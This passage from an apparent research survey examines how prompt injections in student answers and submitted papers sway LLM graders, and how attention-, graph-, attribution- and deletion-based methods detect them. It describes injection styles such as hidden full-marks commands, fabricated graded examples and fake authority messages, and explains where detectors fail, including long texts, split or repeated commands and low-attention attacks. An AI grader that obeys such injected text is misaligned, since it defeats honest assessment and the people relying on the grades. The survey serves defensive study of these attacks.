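Detectors that look at wording struggle to distinguish text about instructions from text that is an attack. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection detectors, found that such detectors gave near-certain injection scores to legitimate discussions of security that contained no command. At thresholds that kept F1 at 0.95 or above, every design still flagged well over 10% of the difficult harmless texts from outside sources. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes the same confusion.

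The quotation can still affect the grade if the grader obeys it. Karjus and colleagues allow for this by including inadvertent instructions in their definition of prompt injection. The influence formula is hard to apply here because removing the quotation changes the student's work. A researcher could replace the quoted command with a description of it and compare the grades, but a difference could also arise because a good quotation may deserve some credit.

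A fabricated graded example contains no command, but it still counts as an injection being present, because the student put it there to change how the grader behaves. In one that Li and colleagues used, the question is how a Restricted Boltzmann Machine, a type of neural network, works. The answer is blank, but it receives full marks and praise for explaining the network's layers and training method.

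A model might treat these records as ordinary guidance from the teacher. The attack would then be present and influence the model without being recognised, so a detector that relies on the model recognising attacks would miss it.

### Hidden phrases that expose AI reviewers

*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML's organisers planted injections in 2026 to check whether reviewers who had agreed not to use language models were using them. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF to include both in the review. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models complied more than 80% of the time.

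The trap caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, and ICML rejected 497 papers whose designated reviewers had broken the rule. A person checked every flagged review to make sure it wasn't merely mentioning the hidden text. The same distinction matters for the essay with a quoted command.

The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). Its instructions require a particular opening, a rare technical term or an invented citation, not a better rating. A model can follow such an instruction completely and still give the paper the same score. This is likely but unproven, since Agarwal and colleagues give no figures on ratings. But a forced opening sentence could change the rest of a review, including a rating at the end.

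According to The Scientist, ICML's organisers put hidden prompts in every submitted paper. A perfect presence detector would have flagged them all without identifying any dishonest authors. NeurIPS, another machine-learning conference, also planted such prompts. Sören Auer of Leibniz University Hannover, a reviewer there, at first rejected a paper because he thought its authors had inserted the hidden text, then withdrew the rejection when he found hidden prompts in a second paper. A grader that marks down every submission with an injection would make the same mistake.

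*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) also found such traps outside peer review, in website forms, forums and sign-up pages. They are typically instructions to include a certain word in the response, aimed at any AI that reads them.

The table shows which events each case involves, assuming that no rule prescribes a penalty for injected text.

| Case | Presence | Recognition | Influence | Grade error |
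|---|---|---|---|---|
| The grader ignores the injection | Yes | Unknown | None | Same as without the injection |
| An excellent answer already has full marks | Yes | Unknown | None, even if the model obeys | None |
| The grader marks the answer down | Yes | Possible | Negative | Too low, if the clean grade was right |
| An essay quotes an injection | No | Possible false alarm | Only if the grader obeys the quotation | Possible if it obeys |
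| Fabricated graded examples raise the grade | Yes, without a command | Unknown | Positive | Too high, if the clean grade was right |
| Organisers plant phrases to expose AI reviewers | Yes, but not from the author | Unknown | Probably none on the rating | Probably the same as without the phrases |

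## Attention moving from the rubric to the injected text

A head's attention weights sum to 1, so an injected instruction that attracts attention leaves less for the rubric. Attention diversion is this shift in attention from the rubric to the injected text.

The main detector built on it is Attention Tracker, which Hung and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in the Findings of NAACL, a computational-linguistics conference, in 2025. They designed it for prompt injection in general, not for graders. (Other detectors use the same signal as one ingredient: Yang, Peng and colleagues, in *RAP-ID*, combine lost attention to the system prompt with two other signs of an attack.)

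### The distraction effect

Hung and colleagues began with Llama-3-8B and the Open-Prompt-Injection tests. Each test gives the model an instruction, such as to judge the sentiment of a sentence, and a text to apply it to. In the attacked version, the text also contains an instruction to do something else, such as print "hacked".

In some heads, mainly in the early and middle layers, the last token's attention to the original instruction was much lower when the text contained an injection. The lost attention went to the injected instruction. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect.

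They also compared several styles of attack. The simplest just states the new instruction. Others tell the model to ignore what came before, or supply a fake answer to the original task so that it looks finished. The original instruction received less total attention under the styles of attack that succeeded more often.

This suggests that the signal is related to the injected text's influence and not only to its presence. But the comparison is between styles of attack, so it doesn't show that, within one style, successful attempts drew more attention away from the rubric than failed ones. It also doesn't show that the fall in attention causes the model to follow the injected instructions. Only experiments that alter the model's internals could establish that.

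### Choosing which heads to read

Most heads don't show the effect, so Attention Tracker first finds the ones that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and paired each with an instruction to say a certain word. They made the attacked versions by adding a command to ignore the previous instruction and say a random word.

For each head, they then computed the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of its attention to the instruction, separately for the clean and the injected prompts. They kept the head if

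(μ_clean − kσ_clean) − (μ_injected + kσ_injected) > 0

with k set to 4. This requires a gap between the two means that is large compared with the usual variation around each.

Suppose a head's attention to the instruction averages 0.60 on clean prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.03, and 0.20 on injected ones, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The formula gives (0.60 − 0.12) − (0.20 + 0.16) = 0.12, so the head qualifies. A second head has means of 0.60 and 0.30 but standard deviations of 0.08 and 0.06. For this head, the formula gives (0.60 − 0.32) − (0.30 + 0.24) = −0.26, so it does not qualify, even though its average attention to the instruction halves on injected prompts.

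Very few heads pass. On Llama-3-8B, 0.3% did, or about three of the model's 1,024. Hung and colleagues tried other values of k on a second dataset, from the company deepset:

| Selection | AUROC | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.821 | 1,024 |
| k = 2 | 0.906 | About 106 |
| k = 3 | 0.985 | About 22 |
| k = 4 | 0.986 | About 3 |
| k = 5 | 0.869 | About 1 |

Averaging over every head loses much of the signal. At k = 5, the detector uses only one head and does little better than when it uses all of them. Hung and colleagues call the method training-free because it changes no model weights and uses no existing attack dataset. But the choice of heads depends on those 60 short prompts, which are very different from a grading prompt.

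### A worked score, and the effect of length

With the heads chosen, the detector needs one number per submission. This is the focus score, the average attention that the selected heads H give to the instruction I:

FS = (1/|H|) Σ Attn_h(I), summed over the heads h in H

The detector flags a submission if its focus score falls below a threshold. This table uses invented numbers for a grader with three selected heads. The last column shows what could happen to the clean answer if it were twice as long.

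| Head | Clean answer | Injected answer | Clean answer, twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Mean (focus score) | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.38 |

A threshold of 0.40 separates the clean answer from the injected one, but it also wrongly flags the longer clean answer.

The third column is based on the assumptions that all of a head's attention goes to either the rubric or the answer, and that the extra words match the head's query as well as the original ones. On the short answer, head A puts 0.62 of its attention on the rubric and 0.38 on the answer. Doubling the answer's length adds another 0.38 before softmax rescales the weights, so the rubric's share becomes 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.76), or 0.45. The focus score can't distinguish a long answer from a distracting one because it measures only how much attention the rubric gets,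 not where the rest goes.

(The public code differs slightly from the published formula, as Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, point out. It divides attention to the instruction by attention to the instruction and the data together. In this example the two versions give the same result, because no attention goes anywhere else.)

Real heads may be less sensitive to length. If a head's queries match instructions far better than they match ordinary prose, softmax gives extra prose very little weight. Using Llama-3-8B, Hung and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and varied the length of the text. The focus score fell slowly as the text grew, and they concluded that length has little effect.

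Attention Tracker looks less reliable in later work. *AttnTrace* (2025), which presents a method for finding the passages that led to a model's answer, reports that Attention Tracker's best threshold changes with the length of the context. Kawasaki and Lee retested the detector on the long tool outputs that agents read, and it did little better than chance.

A threshold that a school chooses using short answers may therefore not work for essays. The school could set a separate threshold for each assignment, but only if it had clean answers of similar length to calibrate on, and students' answers to one question can differ in length by far more than a factor of two.

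Another option is to split the text. Attention Tracker ran out of memory on full contexts on the A100 graphics card used for *AttnTrace*, so *AttnTrace* cut each context into chunks of 2,000 words, scored each chunk, and used the lowest score. This keeps the lengths similar, but it makes a false alarm on an honest author's paper more likely. If the detector wrongly flags 2% of clean chunks, and its errors on different chunks are independent, it will wrongly flag about 10% of clean papers with five chunks.

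Splitting also requires running the model on each chunk as well as on the full submission, whereas the detector would otherwise add little computation to the grading call. The detector then measures attention in prompts that the grader never used to decide the grade.

### The original results

Hung and colleagues tested Attention Tracker on five open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2, Phi-3, Mistral, Llama 3 and Gemma 2. All date from 2024 or earlier and are much smaller than the leading commercial models of 2026.

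On 2,000 prompts from Open-Prompt-Injection, the AUROC was 1.00 for four of the models and 0.99 for Gemma 2. The prompts covered five short tasks, including spam detection and grammar correction. On the deepset data, the AUROC ranged from 0.97 to 0.99. PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 0.97 on Open-Prompt-Injection and 0.75 on the deepset data.

These are excellent results, but the instruction in the deepset test closely resembles the one Hung and colleagues had used to choose the heads. The deepset texts come without any instruction for the model to carry out, so the researchers put "Say xxxxxx" in front of every text.

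They also tried 13 other openings on a small Qwen2 model, and the AUROC stayed between 0.89 and 0.98. One opening, the meaningless string "asfdsasd", scored 0.967. That string contains no task for the injected text to conflict with, so a conflict between two tasks can't be the whole explanation. On this dataset, the score may largely reflect whether the text contains something that attracts attention, such as a command. The score would then be useful for detecting such text, but weaker evidence that the model has stopped following its own instructions.

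Grading prompts also have a different layout. Hung and colleagues always put the instruction before the data. In the template that Li and colleagues used for student answers, the rubric comes after the answer, so it is closer to the last token. Different heads could react to an injection in such a prompt, so it would be safer to choose the heads again using prompts with that layout.

Whoever builds the detector must also decide which tokens count as the instruction. A grading prompt contains a role description, a question, a reference answer and a rubric, and a grader that is working properly may need to attend to any of them. If only the rubric counts, the attention score could fall because the grader is correctly comparing the student's answer with the reference answer.

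Attacks that software has refined against a target can be harder to detect than handwritten ones. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a trial of an attention tracker on attacks from two automated search methods. In a plot of the tracker's scores, harmless and adversarial inputs were clearly separated.

At a threshold that gave relatively few false alarms, however, the tracker caught only some of the attacks from one method and did poorly on those from the other. ShieldGemma, a separate classifier, detected most attacks with no false alarms. So a detector whose scores look clearly separated on a plot can still miss many attacks once a threshold is chosen.

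### Attention inside a grader of student answers

Li and colleagues studied attention in an actual grader, Qwen3-4B. They compared sentences by their average attention over all layers and heads, rather than using Attention Tracker.

For a regular response, the sentences of the rubric received attention of between 0.005 and 0.015. When Li and colleagues added a handwritten injection, attention to the rubric fell by about 0.001, compared with about 0.0002 for other parts of the prompt. The injected text received more attention than the rubric.

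The direction of these changes fits attention diversion, but the fall is small, between 7% and 20% of the attention a rubric sentence normally gets. A detector might still work on this grader, because averaging over all heads may hide a much larger fall in a few of them, as it did on Llama-3-8B. Judging whether a fall of 0.001 stands out would require knowing how much attention to the rubric varies between honest answers.

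Next, Li and colleagues added warnings to the prompt. The warning received more attention than anything else, and attention to the rubric rose above attention to the injected text. They then compared three warnings:

| Warning | Position | Attention to the warning | Attention to the injected text | Fall from the unprotected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the marked answer as untrusted data | Before the answer | 0.073 | 0.0095 | 54.5% |
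| Check for common tricks | After the answer | 0.071 | 0.0151 | About 28% |
| Apply only the official rubric and score range | After the answer | About 0.090 | 0.0143 | About 32% |

The third warning received the most attention, but the first reduced attention to the injected text far more, so a warning's share of attention didn't predict the size of this reduction. Reducing attention to the injected text doesn't necessarily mean that a warning prevented a higher grade.

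Li and colleagues attribute the difference to wording and position. The first warning tells the model how to treat the answer before the answer begins, whereas the others come after the injected instruction. This fits the way information flows in these models, since a warning placed first can change the hidden states at the injected tokens, while a later one can change only how the model uses them. But the warnings also differ in content, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations. Testing the same warning in both positions would separate them.

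This case study examines how attention changes but does not test a detector, so it has no threshold, false-positive rate or AUROC. It uses only handwritten instructions, which leaves open whether fabricated graded examples divert attention in the same way. Thirty-two extra questions and answers would probably lower a focus score through their length alone. A detector might catch them for that reason, but it would then also flag honest answers of the same length.

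### A test on paper, résumé and code review

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested Attention Tracker directly on grading tasks in *LongPIBench*. In three of the benchmark's four tasks, a model judges long documents by rating papers from 1 to 9, accepting or rejecting résumés for a job, and approving or refusing code changes. The fourth task is summarising emails. They used GPT-5 to write 100 documents for each task, and ran the detectors with Llama-3.1-8B.

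The injected text was written as a message from someone in authority. In the papers, it was supposedly from the conference organisers, and it said they had already decided to accept the work and wanted the model to rate it highly. The résumés contained a similar message from a supposed hiring manager, and the code changes contained one from a supposed senior engineer. Without a defence, the attack worked on every paper and every résumé.

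The table shows the errors that Attention Tracker and PromptGuard made on these documents.

| Task | Attention Tracker: clean documents flagged | Attention Tracker: injections missed | PromptGuard: clean documents flagged | PromptGuard: injections missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper review | 43% | 3% | 4% | 62% |
| Résumé screening | 35% | 0% | 0% | 42% |
| Code review | 23% | 19% | 0% | 37% |

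With 100 documents per task, each figure could be off by up to about ten percentage points. Even so, Attention Tracker clearly catches nearly all the injections in papers and résumés, but it also flags more than a third of those without injections.

At these rates, if 10 of a conference's 1,000 submissions contained injections, the detector would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 426 honest papers. Only about one in 45 flagged papers would contain an injection. Rejecting the flagged papers automatically would be indefensible, and reading them all by hand would defeat the purpose of using a model.

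Some of these false alarms may come from a threshold that suits shorter texts. With a lower threshold, the detector would flag fewer clean papers, but Liu and colleagues give error rates rather than AUROCs for this test, so it's unclear how many more injections it would miss. Other detectors made more extreme errors. DataSentinel flagged every clean paper, and a classifier based on the language model DeBERTa flagged no papers, clean or injected. Liu and colleagues found similar trade-offs on real documents, including papers that a machine-learning conference had rejected.

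They also found that adding harmless text weakens defences. They suggest that the extra text may dilute the signal, as in the worked example above, or may change the positions of the trusted and injected instructions relative to the end of the prompt. They note that distinguishing between these explanations would require analysing the model's attention or internal representations.

Attention Tracker missed almost no injections in tasks where the attack always succeeded, but missed more in code review, where the attack sometimes failed. The score may reflect how much an injection influences the model, since an injection that has no effect on the model might leave attention on the instructions. But code differs from papers and résumés in many other ways, so testing this explanation would require comparing the scores of successful and failed injections within one task.

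These tasks are close to marking student work, but the model rated a long document or made a yes-or-no decision about it instead of applying a scoring rubric to an exam answer. Student answers are often much shorter, which should help Attention Tracker. But a short answer next to a long rubric and a reference answer is also unlike the prompts on which Attention Tracker did well in 2024.

### Attention as a graph

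Attention Tracker uses only the attention weights from the last token. *Spectral Guardrails*, a paper on ICML's 2026 site, uses the pattern of attention among all the tokens. It treats the tokens as points in a graph and the attention weights as links between them. The paper claims that a successful injection must break this graph apart.

*Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026), a similarly titled paper about agents that make wrong tool calls, describes how to build such a graph. Attention runs from one token to another, so the method first merges the weights in the two directions into a single link. It then combines all the heads in a layer, weighting each by its total attention. Every head has the same total, one unit per token, so this is a plain average.

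If W is the matrix of link weights and D is a diagonal matrix with each token's total link weight, the graph's Laplacian is

L = D − W

Its smallest eigenvalue is always 0. The second smallest, λ₂, is the algebraic connectivity, which measures how hard it is to split the graph into separate parts. One way to calculate it is to give every token i a number xᵢ, with the numbers adding up to 0 and their squares adding up to 1. Then λ₂ is the smallest possible value of

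Σ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²

where the sum covers every pair of tokens and wᵢⱼ is the weight of their link. If two groups of tokens have almost no links between them, giving one group positive numbers and the other negative numbers makes this sum very small.

For example, suppose two rubric tokens are joined by a link of weight 0.5, two answer tokens are joined by another link of weight 0.5, and each of the four links between rubric and answer has a weight of 0.2. Giving the rubric tokens ½ and the answer tokens −½ produces the smallest sum. The links within each pair then contribute nothing and the other four contribute 0.2 each, so λ₂ = 0.8. If those four links weaken to 0.05 each, λ₂ falls to 0.2, and if they disappear, it falls to 0.

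*Spectral Guardrails* offers a proof that a successful injection and a healthy attention graph are "mathematically incompatible". The proof's implications for graders depend on its assumptions. Algebraic connectivity is low only when some group of tokens has weak links to the rest. A proof that every successful injection lowers it must therefore assume that obeying the injected text weakens the links between such a group and the other tokens. That assumption could be in the proof's definition of success or in its description of the model.

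That assumption is plausible for an instruction to forget the task and print "hacked", because the model no longer needs anything from the original instructions. It is much less plausible for a grader. A grader that follows an injected instruction to give full marks may still use the rubric to find the maximum score and the template to format it. If it has to justify the score, it may also draw on the criteria. It can therefore keep attending to the rubric even when the injection has succeeded.

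Low connectivity also wouldn't prove that a successful injection had occurred, even if every successful injection lowered it. A single token anywhere in the text can bring λ₂ close to 0 if its links to all the other tokens are very weak. An irrelevant paragraph in an honest essay might have a similar effect.

The detector is a probe that combines λ₂ with other measures from each layer. On seven models with 1.1 to 14 billion parameters, its AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.99. On the benchmark where wording was least revealing, it scored 0.965, compared with 0.951 for TF-IDF, a simple method that weights words by how often they occur in a text and how rare they are elsewhere. It also beat a DeBERTa-based classifier on two of three benchmarks.

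A lead of 0.014 over word statistics is small for a method that needs access to the model's internals. The paper stresses that the probe never reads the input text, but the model computes its attention weights from that text, so the probe could still pick up typical attack wording indirectly. The probe's accuracy also doesn't confirm the theorem, which concerns only one of the measures. A better test for graders would compare λ₂ on injections that raised the grade with λ₂ on injections that had no effect, using submissions of the same length.

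## Tracing a grade back to the text that caused it

A detector such as Attention Tracker classifies a submission as a whole, so a teacher who gets an alarm on a 3,000-word essay still has to find the passage that triggered it. Attribution methods estimate how much each passage of the input contributed to a given output, such as a favourable review.

Unlike a detector, which can report no injection, attribution always ranks some passage first. In an honest essay, that passage may be the argument that earned the marks. Attribution is therefore most useful when someone already doubts a grade and wants to know which text caused it.

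### How AttnTrace ranks passages

The method in *AttnTrace* ranks passages by the attention they get from the output. It cuts the document into passages of 100 words and then repeats these steps 30 times:

1. Pick 40% of the passages at random.
2. Run an open model on the instruction, those passages and the finished output.
3. For each token in a passage, average the attention it gets from the output tokens, over all heads and layers.
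4. Score each passage by the mean of its five highest token averages.

The method then averages the scores from all rounds and reports the five highest-ranking passages.

Step 4 matters because attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, often full stops, where the model seems to collect the content of a sentence. Suppose an injected passage has five tokens that receive an average attention of 0.010 and 95 that average 0.0002, while each of the 100 tokens in an ordinary passage receives 0.0006. The two passages score almost the same when averaged over all their tokens (0.0007 and 0.0006), but the injected passage scores much higher when only the top five are averaged (0.010 and 0.0006).

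The random selection handles repeated commands. Five copies of a command split the attention between them. A random 40% of the passages contains two of the five copies on average, so each gets a larger share.

*AttnTrace* compares several methods on documents averaging about 11,000 words. Each document contained five copies of a command to give a particular wrong answer, and each method selected five passages. The table gives precision and recall for passages. A selected passage counts as correct if it contained any part of the command.

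| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite the passages it used | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Average attention over the whole passage | 0.77 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| Delete one passage at a time | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| TracLLM, which tests combinations of passages | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

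AttnTrace's recall was close to the maximum possible. Each method could return only five passages, but about six per document contained part of the command because some copies were split across two passages.

Testing one passage at a time did nearly as well in a fifth of the time, without using attention. This method removes everything except one passage and checks how likely the model is to produce the same output. With a grader, it would mean grading each passage by itself. A command to give full marks should then stand out, because few honest 100-word passages would earn them. The method did worse when the planted passages contained false information instead of commands, with a precision of 0.77 against AttnTrace's 0.95 on one set of questions.

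### A hidden instruction behind a favourable review

*AttnTrace* includes one case study on peer review. GPT-4o mini strongly recommended accepting a paper that contained a hidden instruction to give a positive review and recommend acceptance. AttnTrace then searched the paper's 18,350 words in 36.2 seconds and ranked the passage with the hidden instruction first.

GPT-4o mini is a closed model, so the researchers measured attention in Llama-3.1-8B as it processed GPT-4o mini's review. The ranking therefore shows only which passage Llama-3.1-8B connects with the words of the review. GPT-4o mini might have praised the paper even without the hidden text, as GPT-4o did with the papers in Collu and colleagues' small test.

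Removing the top-ranked passages provides better evidence. In a question-answering test with three copies of a command in each document, removing the five passages that AttnTrace ranked highest cut the attack success rate from 82% to 1% on GPT-4o mini and from 60% to 0% on GPT-5. The attention again came from Llama-3.1-8B, so a small open model can locate text that affects a closed one.

Attribution can also make a detector more reliable on long documents. Running Attention Tracker on only the three top-ranked passages raised its AUROC from 0.70 to 0.95 for the simplest form of attack and cut its false-positive rate from 13% to 6%. DataSentinel flagged every clean document without this preselection and only 6% with it, but it also began to miss up to 21% of the injections, depending on the attack.

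### How AttnLocate finds the edges of an instruction

A 100-word passage can contain a ten-word injected command and 90 words of legitimate work. AttnLocate, which Gao and colleagues developed for agents, is designed to mark only the command. It adapts object detection, which draws boxes around objects in images, to a sequence of tokens.

For each token of text from outside sources, AttnLocate summarises the attention it gets from the agent's decision, using the mean, the maximum, the standard deviation and a learned summary. A small neural network called a U-Net compresses this row of summaries to pick up broad patterns, then expands it again to recover exact positions. At each token, the network estimates how likely the token is to belong to an instruction that guided the decision, and how far the token is from each end of that instruction. A separate output estimates whether there is any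 such instruction, so AttnLocate can report that it found none, which AttnTrace can't.

Finally, the software looks up who supplied the marked text. If that source has no authority to direct the agent's action, the action counts as unauthorised.

Gao and colleagues measure how well the marked text matches the real instruction by dividing the number of tokens in both by the number in either. If the instruction covers tokens 101 to 140 and AttnLocate marks 111 to 150, they share 30 tokens and together cover 50, for a score of 0.6. In their tests, the score averaged 0.743 and ranged from 0.692 to 0.858 across individual models.

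Raw attention would have done much worse, because some tokens attract a lot of attention whatever the decision. The training therefore penalises the network more heavily for marking those tokens. On one model, the heavier penalty reduced the false-positive rate from 41.7% to 5.6%, while the true-positive rate fell only from 94.6% to 92.7%. Gao and colleagues warn that attention does not directly indicate influence.

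The main results use a separate detector for each combination of model and attack dataset. A detector trained on the attention of Qwen3-8B still had an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.92 on other models. Length was more of a problem, with the true-positive rate falling from 97% on texts of up to 256 tokens to 86% on those above 2,048, a length that many essays reach.

AttnLocate would also need a different rule for grading. A tool result should rarely decide which action an agent takes next, so it is suspicious when one does. But a student's answer is supposed to decide the grade. A version for graders would have to distinguish the parts of the answer that earn marks from instructions to the grader. Checking where the text came from wouldn't help, because both come from the student.

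### What an attention weight leaves out

AttnTrace and AttnLocate both assume that text receiving a lot of attention contributes a lot to the output. *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor for agents, averages attention over heads and layers and keeps the text around the tokens with high average attention. It goes further than the other two by calling this text "causally important".

But the size of the value vectors matters too. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.6 to an injected token whose value vector has a size of 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a rubric token whose value vector has a size of 1.0. The contributions are

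injected token: 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06

rubric token: 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.20

The rubric token contributes more than three times as much with a third of the weight.

Even these products don't measure each token's effect on the grade. A contribution can raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, and attention weights can't show which because they are never negative. Later layers can also amplify a contribution or cancel it.

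Some evidence suggests that injected commands need attention to work. *AttnTrace* describes an automated search for text that would make a model give a chosen answer while drawing little attention. No text it found both produced the answer and drew nearly as little attention as ordinary text, and AttnTrace still found the injected text in every successful attack. A better search might find text that does both. Even if every successful command draws attention, some text that draws a lot of attention may not affect the output.

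In 2019, before today's language-model graders existed, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace reasoned that if they do, changing the weights should change the prediction. They constructed weights that emphasized entirely different words and still gave nearly the same result.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that on some of the datasets, models did as well with fixed attention weights as with learned ones. If a task hardly needs attention, changing its weights reveals little about tasks that depend on it. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they also found that the constructed weights performed less reliably than the learned ones.

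Jain and Wallace's conclusion was about recurrent networks, an older design, so neither side's results settle how far to trust attention in a modern grader. But their basic test, changing the attention to see whether the output changes, still applies.

### Removing attention to the true topic

Ou (2026), in *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, applied this kind of test to two reasoning models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. "Injected" here means that Ou changed the models' internal activations directly and left the request untouched, unlike in prompt injection. For example, when the request was for a haiku about a cellphone, an altered model wrote one about a quark. When asked to repeat the request, it answered that the request had been about a quark.

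The altered models gave the true topic two to three times as much attention as usual. When Ou removed this attention, the models still wrote about the false topic every time. In unaltered models, removing attention to the true topic made every haiku miss the requested topic, while removing an equal amount of attention to random tokens had no such effect.

A second experiment suggests why. Given the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", certain heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the output. After Ou altered the activations to favour "Alice", these heads attended to "Mary" at least as strongly as before, but they added "Alice" to the hidden state. The attention weights looked normal because the alteration had changed the content the heads were copying.

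If injected text had the same effect on a grader, attention to the rubric could stay high while the rubric no longer affected the grade. But text in a submission resembles Ou's alteration only loosely. A student can't change a model's activations directly, and the closest equivalent in plain text had a weaker effect.

In that comparison, Ou wrote the false topic into the request and added a warning that named the original topic. The 7-billion-parameter model returned to the original topic in six of eight cases. Models with altered activations did so only 3% of the time under the same warning. The study shows that a model can attend strongly to text that has no effect on its output. It is unknown whether ordinary injections ever cause this.

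### Heads that push a rating up or down

In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) studied two models trained specifically as graders, Themis and Prometheus. Both rated summaries of news articles on a scale of 1 to 5. For each summary, GPT-4o produced a second version with one error, such as a misspelling or the wrong name. The researchers then looked for the parts of each grader that made the rating change.

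They intervened on one component at a time and calculated

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

For individual heads, X measures how strongly the model prefers the clean summary's rating to the flawed summary's. X_clean is its value on the clean summary, X_corrupt is its value on the flawed one, and X_patched is its value on the flawed one after the intervention. If X is 2 on the clean summary, −2 on the flawed one and 1 after the intervention, the effect is 3/4, which means the intervention restored three quarters of the difference between X_clean and X_corrupt.

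Each model has 1,024 attention heads. Vasava and Jiang switched them off one at a time while the model rated the flawed summary. Switching off some heads moved the rating closer to that of the clean summary, while switching off others moved it further away. Typically, this means that the first group had been lowering the rating and the second had been keeping it from falling further.

In Themis, 30% of the attention heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, nearly five times as many as an even spread over its 32 layers would give. In Prometheus, 40% were in layers 10 to 15, about twice as many as an even spread would give. Feed-forward blocks in later layers then turned the result into a score. Vasava and Jiang write that the narrow band in Themis implements the rating verdict. That seems too strong, because 70% of the heads with a clear effect are outside the band.

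An average over all heads therefore mixes heads that raise the rating with heads that lower it and many that do neither. A detector for graders might do better by focusing on the heads that affect the score. But these experiments used errors in summaries, not injected instructions, and left out the pairs whose ratings barely changed, so an instruction to give full marks might work through other heads. Switching off the band while the grader scores injected submissions would test this, although it could also stop the grader from penalising real mistakes.

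The closest experiment on injected text involves agents. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, took internal states from runs in which an agent had obeyed an injected instruction and put them into runs in which it had resisted. At layer 20, this raised the attack success rate to 65%, compared with about 6% for random states. The reverse swap lowered the success rate in the hijacked runs to 15%. The states at that layer affect whether the attack works, but each swap replaces the whole state, so it doesn't show which part matters.

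Yu and colleagues also changed only the part of the state that indicates whether a command is an instruction or data. In tests on 100 pairs of prompts that called for different tools, the change never altered the model's choice of tool at layers 8 to 16, but it did so in 82% to 98% of cases at layers 18 to 22. A classifier could tell instructions from data before the layers where the change had a strong effect. A detector can therefore read a signal accurately at a layer where changing it doesn't affect what the model does.

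### Deleting the passage and grading again

A tester can check a single grade more directly by deleting the suspected passage and grading the submission again. This also works on hosted graders. If the passage is exactly the injected text, the change in the grade is the injection's influence as defined earlier.

Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, use deletion to define causal influence in agents:

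Δ = log P(Y | C) − log P(Y | C without X)

Y is the agent's action, C is everything in its context, and X is the passage being tested. For a grader, Y could be a score. If the probability of full marks is 0.60 with the passage and 0.10 without it, Δ is log 6, or about 1.8. If the grader's host reveals these probabilities, they can be used to detect an influence too small to change the most likely score.

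Kim and colleagues treat untrusted text as suspicious if it has more influence than the user's request. This test doesn't suit grading, where the student's answer ought to have a strong influence. It would be better to compare the influence of a suspect passage with that of an innocent passage of the same length from the same submission.

Suppose an essay averages 8.0 out of 10 over five gradings. The average falls by 2.4 points, to 5.6, without the suspected passage, and by 0.4 points, to 7.6, without an innocent passage of equal length. The 2.0-point difference between the two drops comes from something particular to the suspected passage rather than from the essay being shorter. Several innocent passages would give a fairer comparison than one, since some paragraphs raise the grade more than others.

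This example takes 15 gradings. Testing every 100-word passage of a 3,000-word essay in the same way would take 150, plus five for the full essay. An attribution method can avoid most of these gradings by choosing which passages to test, even if its ranking doesn't prove that a passage caused the grade.

The tester can also mask the passage by replacing it with neutral filler of the same length, which keeps the rest of the text in position. Filler can affect a grade too, so the tester also needs to mask the innocent passage in the same way.

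When a suspected injection is removed, a grader that writes feedback before its score has to write both again. Kim and colleagues warn that removing an injection may not be enough if the agent's earlier reasoning includes it, because the model can then repeat the attack from that reasoning. Similarly, a grader that keeps its old feedback might keep the inflated score.

### What deletion can miss

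The most serious weakness of deletion is that it handles repeated commands poorly. In the comparison above, deleting one passage at a time had a precision of only 0.17, because the other four copies of the command still affected the grade. Deleting all the suspected passages together solves this if the tester has found every copy.

Fabricated graded examples raise the same problem. Deleting one of 32 leaves 31 that show the same pattern, so the tester has to delete the whole set. The tester then can't compare the result with the effect of deleting a harmless passage of the same length, because a short exam answer doesn't contain one.

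An attacker can also split a command into pieces that look harmless separately. Deleting a necessary piece should stop the attack, but the tester first has to suspect that piece. *AttnTrace* reports a test with commands split into four pieces at random positions. Its method found 77% to 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset.

Deleting an injected command won't change the grade if the answer deserves full marks anyway, and a small effect can be hidden by the variation between repeated gradings. A grader that misapplies the rubric may also give the same wrong grade with or without the passage. Detecting that error requires a different test, such as regrading with a deliberately false answer key.

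A large drop in the grade can also mislead. Deleting the decisive step of a proof could lower the grade more than deleting a command to give full marks, even after each drop is compared with the drop from deleting an innocent passage. The test can show that a passage raised the grade, but someone still has to read the passage to decide whether it deserved those marks.

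## Classifiers trained on hidden states

The labels used to train a probe determine which of the four events it detects. Presence is easy to label because whoever adds the injections knows where they are. To label influence, researchers have to run the model and check whether each injection worked.

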